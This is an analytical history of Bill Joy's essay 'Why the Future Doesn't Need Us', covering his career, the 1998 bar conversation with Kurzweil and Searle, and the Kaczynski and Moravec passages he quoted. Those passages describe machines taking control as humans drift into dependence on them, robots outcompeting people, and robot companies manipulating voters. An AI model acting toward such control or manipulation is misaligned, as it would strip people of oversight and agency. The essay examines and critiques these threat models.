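# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us": how he came to write it and how it was received

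## Bill Joy and his field before 1998

*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is a long essay by Bill Joy that the American magazine *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, where robotics includes machine intelligence) could end the human species, and that people should therefore give up some lines of research. Other writers had already issued similar warnings, but Joy was an unusual person to give one. He was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large maker of the computers on which the internet ran, and he had spent some twenty-five years building the sort of technology he now wanted to restrain.

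### From Berkeley Unix to Java

Joy grew up in the suburbs of Detroit, the son of two schoolteachers. He worked midnight shifts as a cook to help pay for his engineering degree at the University of Michigan, which he completed in 1975. That autumn he began graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, where Ken Thompson, one of the two creators of Unix, was spending a sabbatical year. Unix is an operating system, the software that runs a computer and divides its memory and processor time among programs. Thompson's employer, Bell Labs, made the source code available to universities, so students could read and change it.

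Marshall Kirk McKusick, who worked with Joy on the Berkeley version of Unix, describes how it grew in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999). Joy and a fellow student, Chuck Haley, worked first on a system for teaching the programming language Pascal, then on the text editor, and then on the core of Unix. Early in 1977 Joy put the results on a tape he named the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD, and he sent out about thirty copies over the next year. The second tape, in 1978, included his full-screen editor, vi, which let a programmer move around a page of text and change it in place. Earlier Unix editors worked a line at a time. More than twenty years later, Joy was surprised that vi was still widely used.

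DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, turned this campus project into something much bigger. The agency had linked its research centres by a network, but the centres ran different machines with different operating systems and often could not share programs. DARPA settled on Unix as the common system and in April 1980 gave Berkeley an eighteen-month contract to develop it. Bob Fabry, the professor who had won the contract, assumed that Joy would prefer to finish his doctorate. Joy phoned him at home one night in March and asked to run the project. (He never did finish the doctorate.)

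Under a second contract, Joy added TCP/IP, the set of rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. He started from another firm's early code and tuned it until it ran fast. 4.2BSD, the release that included this work, came out in August 1983. Within eighteen months more than 1,000 sites had licensed it, and McKusick reports that most companies selling Unix machines shipped it rather than AT&T's commercial version.

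By then Joy had left Berkeley. In *Oral History of Bill Joy* (Bochannek, 2011), recorded for the Computer History Museum, he said he left because Berkeley had money to hire people for the project but no offices for them. In 1982 Andy Bechtolsheim, Vinod Khosla and Scott McNealy were starting Sun to make workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists, and they had nobody to handle the software. When they came to see Joy, they looked so young that he took them for junior staff and had them wait in a corner for the senior people to arrive.

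At Sun, Joy moved from software to chips. Motorola, which supplied Sun's processors, would not push for the speed that Sun wanted, so Sun designed its own processor, SPARC, with a small set of simple instructions that the chip could carry out quickly. Joy was one of its designers. Around 1990 he moved to Aspen, Colorado, to run a small research group at a distance from the company, and he turned to software for networks. Other engineers at Sun had developed the programming language Java for a hand-held device, and Joy's group committed its resources to it. A Java program is meant to give the same answer on any make of computer. Sun announced the language in 1995. Jini was a later system for letting devices on a network find and use one another.

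### The adviser on fragile software

In February 1997 President Clinton made Joy co-chairman of a new committee on information technology. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Interim Report on Information Technology Questions and Answers* (1998) describes a 26-member committee whose task was to advise on federal research programmes. Joy's co-chairman was Ken Kennedy, a computer scientist at Rice University. The members included Danny Hillis, the supercomputer designer whom Joy later consulted about his fears.

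The committee delivered an interim report on 10 August 1998. According to the White House's *Interim Report to the President* (1998), the committee's two main findings were that the government spent too little on information technology research and aimed too much of the money at near-term problems. The members also complained that the country depended on software that was "fragile, unreliable" and very hard to build. The organisers of a workshop for the National Science Foundation (NSF) later quoted this passage.

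The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee sent its final report, *Information Technology Research* (1999), to Clinton on 24 February 1999 under the names of Joy and Kennedy. The committee called the country "dangerously dependent on large software systems whose behavior is not well understood" and asked for annual research spending to rise by $1.37 billion by 2004. Of that increase, $540 million, the largest share, was for software, and $100 million was for research on social and economic effects, including harmful ones. A week earlier, *Software Research*, a set of committee slides by Farber, Garcia-Molina and colleagues (1999), including Joy, had listed the tax service, air traffic control and the Year 2000 bug as examples of software fragility.

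Joy's essay rests partly on the claim that engineers build less reliably than they think. A version of that complaint appears in the August 1998 report, which predates the conversation that started his alarm, so he did not invent it afterwards to suit the argument. In February 1999, some months after that conversation, he signed a letter requesting more research that was "visionary and high-risk"; a year later he was asking for limits on research. The letter is limited evidence of his own views, since the committee dealt with computing and the letter spoke for all its members. But it does suggest that he had not yet turned whatever unease he felt that winter into a public position.

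Joy held no government post when he wrote the essay. The White House had announced his and Kennedy's successors as co-chairs on 18 August 1999, in *President Clinton Names Raj Reddy and Irving Wladawsky-Berger as Co-Chairs* (1999).

### Why people in the industry listened

Programmers knew Joy through work they used every day. Salon (2000) described the system developed during his Berkeley years as so good that DARPA adopted it as its preferred environment. *Fortune* put him on its cover as the "Edison of the Internet", according to an author note from the publisher BenBella Books. He had written operating systems, designed processors and advised a president. He had also grown rich from this work, so his warning was hard to attribute to envy or ignorance of the business.

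Joy acknowledged the limits of his expertise in the essay, describing himself as more a computer architect than a scientist and as someone who entered the debate as a generalist. He could speak from his own work about how complex systems fail and how fast chips were improving. But much of the essay concerns viruses, genes and the chemistry of molecular machines, which he knew as an outsider, through reading and friends.

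### What he believed about intelligent machines

Joy remembered Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* from high school, and as a teenager he watched the original *Star Trek* on Thursday nights, when his parents went bowling. He took from the series the idea of a future dominated by ethical humans. He thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and nothing at work changed his mind. Looking back on his Berkeley years, he wrote that he "saw no robots here, or anywhere near". He never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine when he worked on software and microprocessors, because the products were too fragile and plainly lacked the ability to think.

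Joy dealt with this fragility daily, because he worked on parts of the system that must never crash. He told Bochannek that such work gives a programmer "a particularly perverse view of the world", because the programmer is always asking what happens if the memory runs out or a number is wrong, and how to keep the damage from spreading. After twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, he thought they were "not nearly there yet", and he concluded more generally that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities".

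That lesson is reassuring as long as intelligent machines seem remote, because people who cannot write a dependable operating system will not soon write a mind. It becomes alarming once someone is convinced that such machines are coming anyway, since the same fallible engineers will be building them. Between 1998 and 2000, Joy kept his low opinion of engineering but changed his estimate of how soon the machines would arrive. One might object that engineers who overestimate their designs probably also overestimate how soon they will produce a thinking machine. Joy's only real answer in the essay is the expected growth in computing power.

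That growth is known as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The total gain depends heavily on when the doubling stops. Ten years bring five doublings, a factor of 32, while thirty years bring fifteen, a factor of about 33,000. People also use the name loosely for computing power, which doubles closer to every eighteen months, so thirty years bring twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold gain. Joy gave that figure for 2030 in the essay, and he thought it enough for the machines that the robot enthusiasts imagined. Until 1999, though, he had expected chips to start running into physical limits around 2010. On that forecast, computers would get perhaps 30 to 100 times better before progress slowed, and the robots would remain fiction.

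### Self-replication, assemblers and the word "Luddite"

Self-replication is the ability of a thing to make working copies of itself. Joy usually contrasted it with a bomb, which goes off once. In Casey Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, later in 2000, his example was influenza. One person sneezes, another catches the virus, and the virus uses the new body to make more of itself, without a factory or any further human decision. Growth is again by doubling, so if something copies itself once an hour, and each copy does the same, one becomes nearly 17 million in a day, provided that the material and energy last. Joy knew self-replication from computer networks, where a runaway program could at worst disable machines or bring down a network, but he now worried about copying in the physical world.

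Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre, where the parts are single atoms and molecules. The physicist Richard Feynman sketched the idea in a lecture in 1959, and the engineer Eric Drexler made it popular with his book *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Drexler's central device was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build objects atom by atom. It would also have to build other assemblers, because one working alone would be too slow. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler placing a million atoms a second would need well over a billion years to put that gram together. If it first made copies of itself, and the copies made copies, the job would become feasible. The same ability to copy itself would make an escaped assembler dangerous. Nobody had built an assembler when Joy wrote.

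The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s because they believed it threatened their livelihoods. In the technology business of the 1990s, people used the word to insult anyone who objected to a new technology, which let them avoid answering the objection. Joy expected to be called one, and closed the account of his career with the words "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite". He also defended two friends, critics of genetically modified crops, against the label. He did call Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs, a Luddite, but insisted that this did not refute Kaczynski's argument.

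### Dates, and where they come from

The dates of the committee's work come from government papers. Those of Joy's change of mind come from his essay.

- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, which Joy reads with pleasure.
- October 1989: Joy speaks at the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology.
- 1989–90: Joy moves to Colorado.
- 1995: Sun announces Java.
- February 1997: Clinton names Joy co-chairman of the advisory committee.
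- 10 August 1998: the committee delivers its interim report.
- Autumn 1998: Joy talks with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar.
- 24 February 1999: the committee delivers its final report.
- Summer 1999: the physicist Brosl Hasslacher tells Joy that molecular electronics, circuits whose working parts are single molecules, has become practical.
- 18 August 1999: the White House announces Joy's successor.
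- April 2000: *Wired* publishes the essay.

Joy gave no dates for some of the steps in between, such as reading the roboticist Hans Moravec or having dinner with Hillis in Los Angeles.

The main source for how Joy's thinking developed is therefore Joy himself, who says he was writing more than a year after his first meeting with Kurzweil and Searle. Other people can confirm that a conversation took place or that a book said what he quoted from it, but only Joy can report how each affected his thinking. Where McKusick's history allows a check on the earlier years, the essay matches it on the order of events but is less precise about details. For instance, Joy wrote that he got a job "working for Darpa", when the university employed him on a DARPA contract.

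Joy gave another account of the essay's origin in 2011, when Bochannek asked him what had inspired it. He spoke of the utopian mood of the time and of dangers that nobody was managing, and did not mention Kurzweil. He said he had found his "story arc" while working on a poverty project at the Aspen Institute, and had then taken it to the editor of *Wired* because the story "needed to be told in a certain way" and he wanted help telling it. The two accounts are compatible, since what first frightened Joy may not be what later made him write. But an editor helped shape the essay's narrative, which opens in a hotel bar, and it may present Joy's discoveries in a tidier order than he made them.

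## The 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil and John Searle

Joy traced his fear to one evening in the autumn of 1998 at Telecosm, a conference hosted by George Gilder, a writer on technology and investment. Joy and Ray Kurzweil were both speakers. Kurzweil had invented the first machine that read print aloud to blind people and later worked on speech recognition. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, due out the following January, forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. At Telecosm he gave a talk and then debated this forecast on a panel with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness.

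### The evening and its witnesses

Joy missed both the talk and the panel. As Joy told it, he was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over, and the two men resumed their dispute. In Joy's short and rather vague account, Kurzweil claimed that technology would improve ever faster and that people would become robots "or fuse with robots or something like that". Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil also gave Joy part of a preprint of the book, and reading it made Joy more uneasy.

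Kurzweil confirmed the meeting at least twice. In *The 21st Century*, the text of a November 2000 talk, Kurzweil (2001) said the conversation took place in a bar at Lake Tahoe, with Searle present. Three nanotechnology researchers had just chided him for the conversation because it had apparently started Joy on his campaign. Kurzweil had expected his exchanges with Searle to cause more controversy.

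Kurzweil told the story again in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion that Edward Rothstein chaired and *Partisan Review* printed. He said that Joy's essay came out about eight months after the meeting, but the gap was actually about a year and a half. His memory of the dates is therefore unreliable, though he had no obvious reason to invent the bar. He also said that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he deliberately wrote about them in the second, and Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios". This fits Joy's account of being alarmed by the preprint, though Kurzweil did not mention giving it to him.

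William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, moderated the panel. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski (2021) also put the conference at Lake Tahoe in the fall of 1998. He remembered that the baseball players Mark McGwire and Sammy Sosa were competing for the home-run lead at the time. The regular season ended on 27 September, so the conference probably took place in September. After the discussion, Dembski wrote an article for the magazine *First Things*, and a shortened version appeared in *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil and the Critics of Strong AI*, the 2002 book that grew out of the panel. His recollection supports Joy's account of the public event but does not mention the bar.

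Between them, Kurzweil and Dembski confirm where the conversation happened, who took part and what the quarrel was about.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil thought most people misjudge the future because they assume progress will continue at its present speed. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), he called this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasted it with his law of accelerating returns. He argued that technology grows exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Success also attracts more money and people, so the growth rate itself rises. By his count, computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and about every year by the end.

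Kurzweil accepted the objection that exponential growth in any single technology eventually stops, just as rabbits in Australia multiply only until they run out of food. But he thought another technology would take over each time. He had plotted 49 well-known computers on a graph, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. The growth continued through early calculating machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits built from molecules to take over when integrated circuits reached their limits.

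Kurzweil extended the law to technical progress in general, whose rate he believed was doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is right if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, but if the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. More seriously, nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress". The curve for computers is much better evidence, because calculations per second for a given price can be measured.

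To turn that curve into a date for intelligent machines, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He took 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and assumed that each connection performs about 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

Kurzweil thought this estimate of 20 million billion was on the high side, because an engineer had reproduced parts of human hearing in software using 100 to 1,000 times less computing than the same estimation method would give.

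He then estimated when machines would reach this figure. Because smaller transistors also run faster, he reckoned that each two-year doubling under Moore's law quadrupled computing power, or doubled it every year. He described the machines of 2000 as roughly a million times simpler than a human brain and body. A millionfold gain takes about twenty doublings, which puts the date at 2020. Tech Monitor, in a short notice of the book, reported the same date for computers overtaking the brain in computing power.

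Kurzweil said that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. If the computing power that a thousand dollars buys doubles every year, his prediction implies that a thousand-dollar machine would match a single brain shortly before 2020.

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's power. If Kurzweil's estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only ten years. Joy's own figure assumes a slower doubling, every eighteen months, which puts the same gain at 2030.

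Kurzweil agreed that computing power was necessary but not sufficient for a mind, since a fast computer still needs software. He proposed that researchers develop that software by scanning the brain in fine detail, working out what each region does and reproducing its methods. He expected them to have all the raw data by 2030, probably by sending billions of tiny scanning devices through the brain's capillaries.

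Copying the brain might let engineers get around the poor design skills that Joy complained of, but it is also the weakest part of Kurzweil's forecast. He had a long record of measurements for computing power, but the scanners needed to copy a brain did not exist, and detailed models covered only a few parts of it.

In the last step, Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines. He pointed out that surgeons were already treating deafness and Parkinson's disease with implants. Later devices would add connections to healthy brains, and by 2040 a typical person would do some of their thinking with nonbiological hardware. Eventually people would move their minds into computers altogether and be immortal as long as they kept backups. "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote in the book. He expected that anyone who refused would fall far behind, and Dembski notes that Kurzweil called such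 people "pets".

### Searle's objection

Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for handling them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the instructions, the person passes back symbols that those outside take as good answers, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer likewise manipulates symbols by their form, and that no amount of manipulation enables it to understand what they mean.

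Searle applied this to Kurzweil's book in his review *I Married a Computer*, in The New York Review of Books of 8 April 1999. Kurzweil wrote an angry letter, which the magazine printed with Searle's reply on 20 May. The exchange is the best available guide to what Joy had heard them arguing about.

Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system, like a computer's central processor. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the enormous pile of notes the man would have to make, just as Kurzweil himself understood English although none of his neurons did. Searle thought this missed the point, because if the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, neither does the whole system, which has only more symbols to work with.

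Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation of the brain with a real one, since nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. Kurzweil answered that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest one, and that he had in mind a "functionally equivalent" brain of that kind. Searle asked what the function was supposed to be. He said his pocket calculator matched or beat him at producing answers to sums but did not have the conscious thoughts he had while doing them.

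The roboticist Hans Moravec took Kurzweil's side. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) called the Chinese Room "hoary" and blamed the dispute on a gap between traditional philosophical intuitions about the mind and newer scientific ones.

Searle's position was narrower than the one Joy reported, since he did not claim that robots could never be conscious. He saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that caused consciousness through chemistry different from that of neurons, provided it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he denied that a program could supply those powers merely by being the right program.

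Neither version reassured Joy, probably because the Chinese Room puts no limit on what a machine can do. Searle assumes that the room gives good answers, and argues that good answers do not prove understanding. But a machine could take a person's job by giving better answers, whether or not it understood them. In the same exchange, Kurzweil and Searle argued over whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had really been thinking when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though the answer would not have changed the result of the match.

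Searle's objection may even make Kurzweil's forecast bleaker, because its hopeful outcome requires people to survive the move into a computer. In his review, Searle asked which one would really be him if his old body were still alive after the transfer, and what would happen if he made a thousand copies. If Searle was right about programs, the copies might not be conscious at all. Humanity could disappear and leave behind only software that claimed to be fine. Kurzweil expected the machines of 2040 to claim to be conscious and to convince most people. He admitted that this was "a political prediction" and that no measurement could settle whether the machines were conscious.

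Searle had an argument that could have calmed Joy, though Joy did not report hearing anything like it in the bar. In his reply to Kurzweil, Searle complained that the book contained almost nothing about how the brain works, and that existing technology, however impressive, did not support its predictions. His main concern was consciousness, but the complaint also counts against the forecast of capable machines, since the plan was to copy the brain.

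### What changed in Joy's mind

Joy already believed that genetic engineering and nanotechnology were giving people the power to remake the world, but this had not made him anxious. The conversation added the prospect of intelligent machines as a "near-term possibility", perhaps only twenty or thirty years away.

The argument seems to have affected Joy largely because it came from Kurzweil. By his own account, the idea was not new to him, but he wrote that he was now hearing it "from someone I respected", and that Kurzweil's "proven ability to imagine and create the future" made it more startling. He had missed the talk, so he first heard the case for the idea during a bar argument about consciousness, where Kurzweil was unlikely to go through his graphs.

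It was reasonable for Joy to defer somewhat to Kurzweil, who had spent his career getting machines to recognize patterns such as printed letters and spoken words, and knew more about the subject than Joy did. Kurzweil also claimed to have foreseen, in the late 1980s, that internet use would explode in the mid-1990s. But building a reading machine shows that an inventor can judge what is feasible over a few years, and is much weaker evidence that he can predict progress in brain scanning three decades ahead.

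Other experts heard the same case and were not persuaded. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, told Kurzweil in their 2001 exchange that nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive. He did not think Kurzweil's speech-translation example counted as intelligence, because such systems worked only within a restricted subject.

Joy's view of computer chips is the strongest sign that he had not yet fully accepted the argument. Kurzweil's dates require computing power to keep doubling past the limits of silicon. In the autumn of 1998 Joy still expected a slowdown from about 2010, and it was "not obvious" to him that a replacement for silicon would arrive in time. He changed his mind only in 1999, for reasons that came from other people. So for some months he was worried by a forecast that his own professional judgement gave him grounds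 to doubt. This is not necessarily irrational, because if the possible loss is human extinction, even a modest chance that Kurzweil was right would be enough to worry about. But it suggests that in 1998 Joy took the forecast partly on trust and found a technical reason to believe it later.

Joy accepted Kurzweil's forecast of what engineers would be able to build but disagreed about the likely result. Kurzweil presented the merger with machines as good news, while Joy's reaction to the preprint was that Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". Joy later consulted Danny Hillis, whose scientific knowledge he respected above anyone else's. Hillis told him that people would get used to the changes, but Joy did not simply defer to him either and went on worrying. By then he was carrying Kurzweil's book around and showing friends the page that had disturbed him most, a passage Kurzweil had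 quoted from Theodore Kaczynski.

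## The passages by Kaczynski and Moravec

Kurzweil printed the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", and readers had to turn the page to find out who had written it. Joy later reproduced all three paragraphs in *Wired* and, like Kurzweil, revealed only after them that the author was Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

### The argument as a tree

Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Large organized systems of machines then do all the work, and the fate of human beings depends on who makes the decisions.

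- If the machines decide without human oversight, nobody can guess how they will behave, and the human race is at their mercy.
- If people keep control, ordinary people may still run their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. The outcome then depends on the elite's character.
  - A ruthless elite may simply kill everyone else.
  - A humane elite may use propaganda, or psychological or biological methods, to lower the birth rate until everyone else dies out.
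  - An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may feed everyone, find everyone a hobby and treat anyone who complains. Life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to alter people's minds or bodies to make them put up with it. They might be happy, but Kaczynski thought they would have the status of domestic animals.

Kaczynski expected the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to put machines in charge. He answered that people would drift into dependence on machines, without deliberately handing over power and without the machines seizing it. People would let machines make some decisions because the results were better. As society grew more complicated and the machines improved, people would delegate more. Eventually the decisions that kept everything running would be too complex for any human being to make well, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching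 them off "would amount to suicide".

A power company might let a program balance supply and demand because the program wastes less fuel. It might then retire the operators who used to do the job, and later connect so many small generators that no team could do it by hand. Nobody at the company would have decided to give up control, but the managers could no longer switch the program off without causing a blackout.

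Joy read the passage as a case of unintended consequences. He compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which produced resistant malarial mosquitoes. The antibiotics comparison works fairly well, since each prescription may be sensible on its own while the harm builds up across all of them. But resistance surprised many of the people who prescribed the drugs, whereas people in Kaczynski's story could see the dependence coming and still have good reasons to take each step.

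### What the extract left out

The three paragraphs are numbers 172 to 174 of FC (1995), *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a 35,000-word manifesto. "FC" was Kaczynski's pen name. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a paper on his moral reasoning, he had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs. He sent the manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in June 1995 and threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of them published it. The Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication, and the *Post* printed it on 19 September.

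The extract presents a starker choice than Kaczynski offered in the full manifesto. There he went on to consider what would happen if artificial intelligence failed. He thought that simpler machines would still leave a growing surplus of less able workers, and that employers would demand ever more training and obedience from the rest. He also imagined a world in which machines do the important work and people keep busy shining one another's shoes. He admitted that his scenarios did not cover every possibility.

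Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to increase stress and instability until industrial society collapsed everywhere. The survivors would then live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen and hunters. He accepted that this would do terrible harm.

Joy adopted none of Kaczynski's programme. The manifesto opens with the claim that the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "have been a disaster for the human race". Joy thought the same revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life", and he wanted people to give up certain dangerous lines of research while keeping the rest of modern technology. Nothing in the three paragraphs leads to Kaczynski's programme either. Someone can believe that people may drift into dependence on machines and conclude only that people should keep the skills and equipment to manage without them.

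### Should Joy have quoted a murderer?

Joy had personal reasons to detest Kaczynski, one of whose bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Kaczynski targeted scientists and leaders of the technology business, and Joy felt that he "could easily have been the Unabomber's next target". He called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. In a note to the essay, he quoted Gelernter on the newspapers' decision to publish Kaczynski's manifesto. Gelernter said he would have advised against publication, although he recognized that it had led Kaczynski's brother to identify the bomber, and he guessed he was glad that nobody had asked him.

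Joy's decision to quote Kaczynski is easy to criticize. Kaczynski had used the threat of murder to get readers, and the newspapers printed him under that threat, but Joy was under no such pressure. Joy also had another source in Moravec, who had never hurt anyone and had described a similar future in his own book.

In Joy's defence, a murderer can make a sound argument, and Kurzweil had already put the passage in a book. Joy found it persuasive, and it would have been dishonest to repeat the idea and hide its source. Delaying Kaczynski's name was also useful because it made readers judge the reasoning before they knew whose it was.

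But the quotation did cause problems for Joy. The front matter of *Technological Slavery*, a later collection of Kaczynski's writings, lists Joy among the technophiles who "expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's work. It quotes Joy but silently omits the sentence in which he calls the bombings murderous. Joy had written that he saw merit in "this single passage", which the book changed to "[Kaczynski's writing]". As early as March 2000, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* noted that "sensationalists" had seized on the extract although it was not Joy's thesis. In 2003, Joy complained that readers mistook Kaczynski's words for his own.

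The objection to quoting Kaczynski does little to weaken Joy's main argument, which concerns technologies that copy themselves, a subject the extract never mentions. But it is a strong criticism of his judgement, because he could have left the extract out and lost little except the reader's shock at learning who wrote it.

### Moravec and the marsupials

Around the same time, Joy found Moravec's *Robot* and was surprised by how well it supported Kaczynski. Moravec was a founder of the robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, so he was hardly hostile to the technology. *Progress in Robotics* (2000), a review of the book by the mathematician James Case, reports Moravec's estimate that 100 trillion instructions a second would match overall human performance. This is 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Unlike Kurzweil, Moravec based his estimate on how much computing an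 efficient program needs to do what a piece of nervous tissue does. He expected machines to reach human intelligence by about 2040.

The passage Joy copied starts with South America, which was once an island populated by marsupials, including versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems came down from the north. Moravec says they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

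Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people "in a completely free marketplace". Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and each could pay more for land or power than a person could, because it would make more from them. Prices would rise until people could no longer afford what they need to live, even if no robot was hostile to them.

People can always find something worth trading, even with partners who do everything better, as an economist might point out, but that does not guarantee them a living. Suppose a robot costs a dollar an hour to run, does ten times as much work as a person, and comes in unlimited numbers. Nobody would then pay a person more than ten cents an hour, so everyone could have a job and still be unable to afford enough food to survive.

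Moravec immediately qualified the argument by noting that people do not live in a completely free market, because governments collect taxes. He thought that taxes on robot industries could support everyone "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He had already worked out the details in Moravec (1993), *The Age of Robots*. Voters would tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said it would eventually reach birth. Robots would have no vote. Lawmakers would write something like the whole of corporate law into the companies' software so that they would not want to cheat, and these companies would jointly suppress any that went rogue.

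Joy's selection makes Moravec sound more frightening than he meant to be. Joy mentioned the taxes and the laws requiring robots to be "nice", but he called the passage "a textbook dystopia" and quoted Moravec on how dangerous a human being could become after conversion into a superintelligent robot. In the 1993 paper, Moravec follows that same worry with a safeguard: anyone who wanted to be converted would have to give up the legal status of a human being and leave Earth. He advertised *Robot* on his web page, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, as a book that suggests arrangements for a comfortable life in an automated economy.

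Joy was right about Moravec's long-term view. Moravec did expect robots to succeed human beings, but he didn't mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and insisted that this was "not oblivion". In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's profile of him for *Wired*, he said that robots "will be a continuation of us" and that they mean our extinction no more than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Elon University's *Superhumanism* page preserves the passage. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec called robots "children of our minds".

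That comparison is doubtful, because parents die of old age whether or not they have children, and the children do not outbid them for food. Moravec could reasonably say that something valuable would survive in the robots, but that would not help people who starved because a robot company had bought the farmland.

### Where the arguments could fail

Both men assume machines that outdo people at everything, but much of what they describe would happen with less capable machines. In a talk on a panel with Joy, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec recalled the slogan of American manufacturers in the late 1980s, when Japanese competitors were beating them: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." The machines of that time could not think, but they only had to be cheaper than workers at particular jobs. Case similarly wrote that one need not believe in robot poets to expect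 robot factories that make most human labour worthless.

Machines do not have to be intelligent for people to depend on them, either. The fragile software that Joy's advisory committee had complained about was a mild version of the problem Kaczynski described, which may be one reason the passage struck Joy.

Kaczynski's step from dependence to loss of control requires the machines to be intelligent. People in a large city depend on electricity and piped water, and many would die if both stopped for good. But they can fire the managers, change the rules or build another plant, because they can tell whether the water is clean without knowing how to run the waterworks. People would lose control to Kaczynski's machines only if they could no longer judge the results or could not replace one machine with another. He treats "the machines" as a single block, but several competing systems might leave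 people with a choice.

Even then, Kaczynski has shown only that people would be at the machines' mercy. He declined to guess what the machines would do. This leaves a large gap for Joy, who warns of extinction, because people could lose control without dying out. His warning also needs an explanation of why the machines would pursue aims that are bad for people.

Kaczynski's scenario of elite control requires only machines that do all the work and obey a few owners. The machines need no aims of their own, but they must also do the work of soldiers and police, or the owners would still need other people to protect them. The scenario's weak point is the claim that the elite must either kill everyone else or keep them as pets. Many people who do no paid work today, including children and pensioners, have votes, property and relatives who care about them. The outcome depends on whether ordinary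 people keep their political power after their labour has lost its value, and Kaczynski assumes that they lose it.

Moravec assumes that ordinary people keep power, so he describes almost the same life that Kaczynski's "soft-hearted liberals" provide as a long, comfortable retirement. He pointed to the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the labour and most citizens seem content. The example suggests that people can be happy without necessary work, but it is less useful on the question of power, because the foreign workers do not govern the citizens and are no cleverer than they are.

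The marsupial example is weaker evidence than it looks. Opossums still live in both Americas, so losing to a superior competitor is not always fatal, and marsupials, unlike humans, could not tax their competitors. Moravec's economic argument is stronger without the example, but it also has a gap. Robots start out as property, so if a robot company outbids everyone for land, the rent goes to the landowner and the profits go to the shareholders, who get richer. Moravec knew this, and wrote in 1993 that owners keep their dividends unless they sell. He also expected the companies to earn most of their income from human customers, whom it would make no sense to starve. For everyone to be priced out, robot companies would have to own themselves and trade mainly with one another.

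His remedy has problems. He warned in the same paper that communities which taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. He also expected companies to study human psychology until they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". If voters are the last defence and the companies can steer them, the comfortable retirement Moravec predicted starts to resemble the drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described.

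### The friends and the dinner

Joy began showing the extract to friends. He would hand them Kurzweil's book, let them read the passage, and watch their faces as they turned the page and found the Unabomber's name. He did not report how many people he tried this on or what most of them said, so the exercise reveals little about how convincing the argument was. A friend's surprise at the name shows only that the passage did not sound like a terrorist's writing. Joy found more material in Moravec's *Robot*.

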